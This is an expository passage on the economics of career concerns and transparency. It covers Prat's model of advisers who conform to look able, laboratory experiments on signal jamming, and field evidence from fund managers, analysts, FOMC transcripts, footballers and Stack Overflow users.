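Employers in these examples could see both managers' actions and the results. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asked whether a principal should want to see an expert's actions. In the basic model, seeing effort removes the incentive to work. Prat found a different harm, which arises when the expert has information the principal needs.

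Suppose a government adviser must recommend either a standard policy, which is right 70 per cent of the time, or an unusual one, which is right the other 30 per cent. Half the advisers are able and receive a signal that is always right. The others receive one that is right 70 per cent of the time. No adviser knows which kind he is. If advisers follow their signals, they are right 85 per cent of the time.

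An able adviser recommends the unusual policy 30 per cent of the time, but a weaker one does so 42 per cent of the time, because he more often recommends it wrongly. If the government sees only the recommendation, it puts the chance that the adviser is able at 0.42 after an unusual recommendation and 0.55 after a standard one. An adviser who wants to look able will therefore keep to himself any information that favours the unusual policy. Every adviser then recommends the standard policy, which is right only 70 per cent of the time, and the government learns nothing about who is able.

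If the government instead sees only whether the policy worked, an adviser's reputation depends on being right. He follows his information, because an unusual signal is correct 71 per cent of the time. If the government always learns the result, also seeing the recommendation does no harm. But results often arrive too late to affect an adviser's career. If the government sees every recommendation but has less than about a 35 per cent chance of learning the result in time, the adviser goes back to recommending the standard policy.

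Prat's argument supports keeping advice confidential until its results are known, as long as the principal can resist looking, but it doesn't support hiding the results. *Costly Transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) showed that even letting the principal see results can make decisions worse when one kind of mistake harms the principal much more than the other. An adviser who wants a reputation for being right cares how often he is wrong, while the principal also cares how much harm each mistake does.

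## Do real people behave as the model predicts?

Career concerns would explain why many people work long hours early in their careers, but so would youthful energy, pride in the work, a contest for promotion or the fear of dismissal. To support the theory, a study has to show that people work harder when their results have more effect on the forecast of their ability. The same person in the same job should work harder when outsiders know less about her ability, or when luck has less effect on her results.

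Researchers who study real jobs can rarely check directly whether people behave as the model predicts. They see output but, like the employers in the model, cannot tell how much of it came from effort. They also don't know what employers believed, so they can't tell whether a raise after a good year reflects that year's output or something else the employer had heard. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, consider it virtually impossible to control for employers' beliefs in field data. Miklós-Thal and Ullrich (2016), in *Career Prospects and Effort Incentives*, add that researchers can't assign career prospects at random.

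Some studies get around these problems by looking at changes in what outsiders can see, which alter how much a result changes the forecast of ability. Others compare newcomers with veterans, assuming that the market knows less about newcomers. Still others look at times when a good reputation becomes more or less valuable. At those times a result still changes the forecast by the same amount, so these studies can show that people care what others think of them, but not that effort depends on how much the forecast changes.

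### Two experiments with opposite results

In a laboratory, the experimenter can set ability and record effort. Irlenbusch and Sliwka (2003), in *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market*, ran what they believed was the first such experiment, with 112 students at the University of Erfurt. In each group, three students played managers and four played firms. A computer gave each manager an ability between 0 and 19, which nobody could see. The firms offered wages, and each manager accepted an offer and chose an effort between 0 and 19, with higher effort costing her more. Her firm received the sum of her ability and effort. All the firms then saw every manager's output and bid again for a second and final period. Each group played twelve rounds, with new abilities each time.

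In half of the sessions, the firms also learned each manager's ability before they bid again. Effort could then no longer raise their estimate of it, so a manager who cared only about money should have made no effort. When ability stayed hidden, the same manager should have chosen an effort of 12 in the first period, because up to that point each extra unit cost her less than it should have added to her next wage.

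Koch and colleagues later ran a simpler version with 84 students in Bonn and London. Firms made offers only after seeing the results, and their profits depended only on ability, so effort created no value. The table shows average effort in the first period of the Erfurt experiment and in the only period of the later one.

| | Ability hidden | Ability revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effort | 12 | 0 |
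| Irlenbusch and Sliwka | 3.54 | 5.60 |
| Koch and colleagues | 6.96 | 4.17 |

In the Erfurt experiment, revealing ability raised effort, the opposite of what the model predicts. The difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and computer problems had left thirteen usable groups. In the later experiment, revealing ability lowered effort, as predicted, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

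The most likely reason for the disagreement is reciprocity. In many earlier experiments, people repaid generous wages with extra work, even when they had nothing further to gain. Managers in Erfurt could do the same, and many worked in the last period, when the theory predicts no effort. Firms seem to have looked for managers who would reciprocate. Even when they knew a manager's ability exactly, they offered her 0.32 more for each unit of effort she had made in the first period. In the later experiment, where a manager's effort was worthless to the firm, they offered 0.02 more.

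The Erfurt result therefore casts more doubt on the assumption that everyone knows how much the agent dislikes work than on the logic of signal jamming. If some people are more willing to work than others, that willingness is a lasting quality that firms want to predict, and revealing ability lets firms see it more clearly. Koch and colleagues argue that reciprocity matters little in markets such as the one for chief executives, where reputation for ability may dominate. But most employers care whether a recruit is hard-working as well as able, and for them the Erfurt experiment may be the more realistic one.

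Effort in the later experiment was well above zero even when ability was revealed. Koch and colleagues attribute this to mistakes. Nobody can choose less than zero, so mistakes can only raise the average. Managers were also slow to learn, because needless effort reduced their earnings but seldom produced a loss. By the end, about half were choosing zero. The gap of 2.8 units between the two conditions is therefore a better measure of the effect of career concerns than the full 6.96 units.

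### Did the firms subtract the right amount?

After the eighth round, Koch and colleagues asked the firms what ability they would infer from each possible result. On average, the answers closely matched the managers' true abilities. The managers' guesses of the firms' answers were nearly right too.

The firms that won the bidding did worse, because the most optimistic firm tends to make the highest offer. Economists call this the winner's curse. The share of accepted offers that lost money for the firm fell from 77 per cent in the first six rounds to 36 per cent in the last six. By losing money on managers they had overrated, the firms learned to discount results.

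Wages rose by 0.38 for each unit of ability and 0.43 for each unit of effort. The two figures are statistically indistinguishable, as they should be when firms see only the sum of ability and effort. But both are far below the predicted slope of 1. That prediction assumes that all managers choose the same effort, so firms can subtract it and recover ability exactly. Effort varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so a high result was partly a sign of high effort. Frankel and Kartik describe this problem for data that some people can inflate more than others.

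Ability had a variance of about 33 in the experiment and effort a variance of about 24. If the two were unrelated, the best straight-line forecast of ability would have had a slope of 33/(33 + 24), or 0.58, so variation in effort explains part of the shortfall. The rest probably comes from careless bidding, since firms that could see ability exactly also raised their offers by only 0.58 per unit of ability.

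Given what firms paid in the later experiment, a manager would have earned most with an effort of 5. Managers chose 6.96 on average, which was somewhat too high but lost them little money. In Erfurt, wages rose by 0.38 per unit of output. The later experiment's parameters follow Erfurt's, and if effort cost the same in both, the most profitable effort in Erfurt would have been 3, close to the 3.54 that managers chose. People in both experiments thus responded fairly sensibly to a reward that was much weaker than the theory predicted.

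Low effort in the experiments doesn't strictly contradict the theory. Luck didn't affect results in the experiments, so some results should never occur in equilibrium, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what firms should infer from them. Koch and colleagues show that any effort from 0 to 12 can therefore be an equilibrium. If a better result can never lower the forecast of ability, 12 is the only equilibrium, but the firms' stated beliefs did not fit it.

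Neither experiment showed the early overwork that Holmstrom's model allows. In Erfurt, the efficient effort level was 12, and managers worked far less than that. The later experiment was designed so that all effort was wasted. Because managers received a new ability every round, no manager's career lasted long enough for employers to become sure of her ability.

### Young fund managers and new analysts

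Investment funds publish their returns, so they are a good place to look for career concerns outside the laboratory. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers of American share funds from 1992 to 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if he lost his fund and either disappeared from the industry's records or reappeared in charge of less money. About 15 per cent of managers were terminated each year.

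A poor year raised the chance of termination more for younger managers. A return ten percentage points worse than the market's, after adjusting for risk, raised that chance by about 7 points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 points for a manager ten years younger. We would expect this if companies know less about young managers and so learn more from each result.

Chevalier and Ellison give two other explanations. Older managers may have become entrenched, which would protect them whatever their company had learned about their ability. Or companies may not believe in stock-picking skill but dismiss managers to please investors who do. Studies of fund returns have found little evidence that good performance lasts. Chevalier and Ellison observe that young managers have the same reason to worry about a bad year whichever explanation is right. But only gradual learning about ability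 supports the theory of how employers form their forecasts.

Young managers also had a reason to be conventional. Among 35-year-olds with the same below-market return, those whose mix of industries was one standard deviation further from the average fund's were 4.5 percentage points more likely to lose their position. Managers seem to have responded to this. Those ten years younger than average kept about 11 per cent closer to the typical mix of industries, and those ten years older took about 7 per cent more risk unrelated to the market as a whole.

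Selection is unlikely to explain the difference, because if unconventional managers lose their jobs more often, the older managers who remain should be more conventional. Another possible explanation is that older managers are richer and so more willing to take risks. The results fit the view that managers herd when young better than Prendergast and Stole's view that the young exaggerate. They provide much less evidence about effort. In separate work, Chevalier and Ellison found only weak evidence that young managers get better returns.

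Analysts who forecast company earnings show a similar pattern. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often.

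All three habits would also make sense for a beginner with no concern for her career. Someone who knows less about a company should wait to hear what others think and give it more weight. The penalty for boldness is harder to explain this way, since it applies even to analysts whose forecasts were as accurate as those of their less bold colleagues. But leaving the profession is not always a sign of failure, because some analysts move to investment firms, and their forecasts are no worse than those of the colleagues who stay.

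Evidence from bonuses is even harder to interpret. Gibbons and Murphy found that bonuses responded more to performance for chief executives near retirement, but Kahn and Sherer (1990) studied managers at one industrial company and found that bonuses responded more to performance for those with less seniority. Chevalier and Ellison note that either pattern can fit a model of career concerns, depending on how effort and ability combine to produce output. Bonuses are therefore a weak test of the model unless the researcher knows that relationship.

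### When central bankers' words became public

An accident at the American central bank came closer to changing the slope itself. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held transcripts of all the taped meetings. The bank soon agreed to publish them, and to publish future transcripts after five years.

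Meade and Stasavage (2008) were the first to use this episode, and found that members disagreed with the chairman less often once they knew the public would read their words. But the economy was changing at the same time, which could also have reduced disagreement. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. They expected that if reputation was behind the change, newer members would be affected more.

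Hansen and colleagues used an algorithm that sorts the words of a transcript into topics, and analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, publication led newer members to use more numbers and cover more topics than their experienced colleagues. In the less scripted discussion of policy that followed, newer members interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less language of dissent. They interpret the first change as harder work and the second as conformity. They also found that newer members gained influence over which topics their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, went on to discuss. This suggests that the newer members' remarks had become more informative overall.

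The prediction that newcomers should respond more depends on how noisy the public record is. In the two-period model, suppose the market's belief about ability has a variance of 4 for a newcomer and 1 for a veteran.

| Fall in the variance of noise | Rise in a newcomer's slope | Rise in a veteran's slope |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 to 10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| From 2 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

In the second row, a clearer record raises the newcomer's slope less than the veteran's because the newcomer's was already high. One committee meeting is probably a noisy guide to anyone's expertise, so the first row is more realistic. Still, the prediction does not follow from the theory alone.

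There is also reason to doubt that newer members worked harder. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) point out that members have important decisions to make and large staffs to do their research, and argue that the wish to appear competent matters more than effort. They estimated a model of the same committee from its deliberations between 1970 and 2008. In the model, members differ in their bias towards high or low interest rates, how well informed they are and how much they value their reputations.

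The estimates suggest that members hide their biases to look competent, and that the benefit usually outweighs the harm from conformity and other distortions. Publishing the deliberations makes a correct recommendation more likely overall, though less likely in booms. On average, it also increases conformity among the governors in Washington and reduces it among the presidents of the regional banks.

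If this is right, publication can improve decisions without making anyone work harder. The conclusion depends heavily on the model used to infer what the members privately knew and which policy was correct. Still, both studies find that members behaved differently when they expected the public to judge them individually.

### Footballers and programmers

Selection for a national football team can make a player's career, and it depends partly on how he plays for his club beforehand. Players at the same club come from different countries, only some of which qualify for the European Championship. Miklós-Thal and Ullrich compared players who could still hope to go to the tournament with a control group of teammates whose countries had not qualified.

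Miklós-Thal and Ullrich found that the prospect of the tournament improved the performance of players with middling chances of selection. Players who are sure of their place have little to gain from another good game and risk injury. *Nomination Contests* (2009), an earlier version of the study, reported that such players held back for this reason, and that younger players responded more strongly to their country's qualification.

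This fits the model with a promotion threshold better than it fits the basic normal model. Comparing teammates rules out many differences between clubs as explanations, but not national pride, which might also drive a player on the edge of selection. A coach may also choose players for their current form rather than for the lasting ability inferred from it, in which case the contest would reward effort directly.

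In another football study, *An empirical test of the career-concerns model*, Gürtler, Deutscher and Gürtler report that a winner's wage is higher when the opponent was stronger. A market that is learning about ability should reward a hard victory more than an easy one, so this finding supports the part of the theory about how forecasts respond to results. It does not by itself show that players try harder because of the higher wage.

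On the website Stack Overflow, programmers answer one another's technical questions without competing for a fixed number of places. They earn public reputation points for good answers but little or nothing for other useful work, such as editing. Xu, Nian and Cabral, in *What Makes Geeks Tick?* (2020), compared the two kinds of activity before and after users found new jobs. Activity that earned reputation fell by about 24 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for the other work.

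Having less free time in a new job should have reduced answering and editing similarly, unless answering needs longer stretches of uninterrupted time. Xu and colleagues present evidence against that explanation. Signalling of the kind Spence described is harder to rule out. An experienced programmer probably knows how good she is, so she may answer questions to prove her skill to employers rather than to influence a forecast that she shares with them. Either motive would weaken once she had the job.

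### How fast do employers learn?

The slope of the forecast depends on how much employers still have to learn about a worker, so we can use evidence on the speed of learning to judge how strong career concerns could be. In *The Speed of Employer Learning* (2007), Lange estimated this speed from the wages of young Americans who had taken an aptitude test that their employers generally did not see. As people gain experience, their wages become more closely related to their test scores, which suggests that employers are discovering ability for themselves. Lange estimated that employers' initial errors about ability fall by half within three years.

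If ability is fixed and three years of results remove half of employers' uncertainty, each year's noise must have three times the variance of ability. The slope after one year is then 1/4. For a worker who never retires and values each year's pay at 0.9 of the previous year's, Holmstrom's formula gives a return to effort of about 1.04 in the first year, 0.90 in the second and 0.47 in the tenth, compared with an efficient return of 1. At this speed of learning, overwork to build a reputation would be slight and brief, unless a good reputation also brought promotion or other rewards beyond a wage equal to expected output.

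This calculation assumes that ability never changes. Kahn and Lange dropped that assumption in *Employer Learning, Productivity, and the Earnings Distribution* (2014). They used pay records and yearly performance ratings for managers at the same American firm that Baker, Gibbs and Holmstrom had studied. Later ratings show what the firm could not yet have known when it set a manager's pay.

Kahn and Lange found that employers do learn about workers' productivity, but that it keeps changing, so pay never fully catches up. This supports the version of Holmstrom's model in which ability changes and career concerns last beyond the first few years. They also calculated how much of the value of new skills workers lose because employers notice the skills late. This loss occurs throughout a career and grows quickly after about fifteen years of experience, when workers have less time left to be rewarded.

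Their evidence concerns the model's predictions about wages, and effort could complicate it. A supervisor's rating reflects effort as well as ability, and some changes in measured productivity may be changes in effort. The records also come from a single firm, which may have learned things about its managers that rival employers didn't know. If so, the managers' outside offers and career concerns would have responded more slowly than the firm's own opinion of them.

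### Predictions without a good test

The experiments compared an incentive that should have been strong with one that should have been zero. None of the studies above measured effort while varying uncertainty about ability or the amount of luck by degrees. They therefore don't test two things the theory implies: that halving the slope halves effort, and that effort among workers who either have a skill or lack it is greatest at an intermediate level of noise.

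Liang and Madsen predict that attribute data reduce effort and circumstance data increase it. The experiments have tested at most the first half of this prediction. Revealing ability in effect gave firms a perfectly accurate test score, the most extreme attribute data possible, and effort fell in one experiment and rose in the other. Neither experiment gave firms information about luck, because luck did not affect the results.

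A new experiment could add luck and give firms either a partial test score or a partial report on luck. The test score should reduce effort, and the report on luck should raise it. A general dislike of being watched, or a wish to look good when watched, could not easily explain opposite responses. Effort would have to be worthless to the firms, as in the later experiment, to rule out reciprocity as a motive.

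The same design could test whether publishing a colleague's result weakens a worker's effort when the two share ability and strengthens it when they share luck. It could also compare confidential with public ratings.

Field tests would be harder because a lender that starts measuring borrowers' financial literacy will usually also change their interest rates and credit limits, and either change could affect repayment. A researcher would need borrowers who know that the lender has new information about them but whose current loans stay the same. To support the model, their repayments would then have to differ depending on whether the information was about their character or their circumstances.
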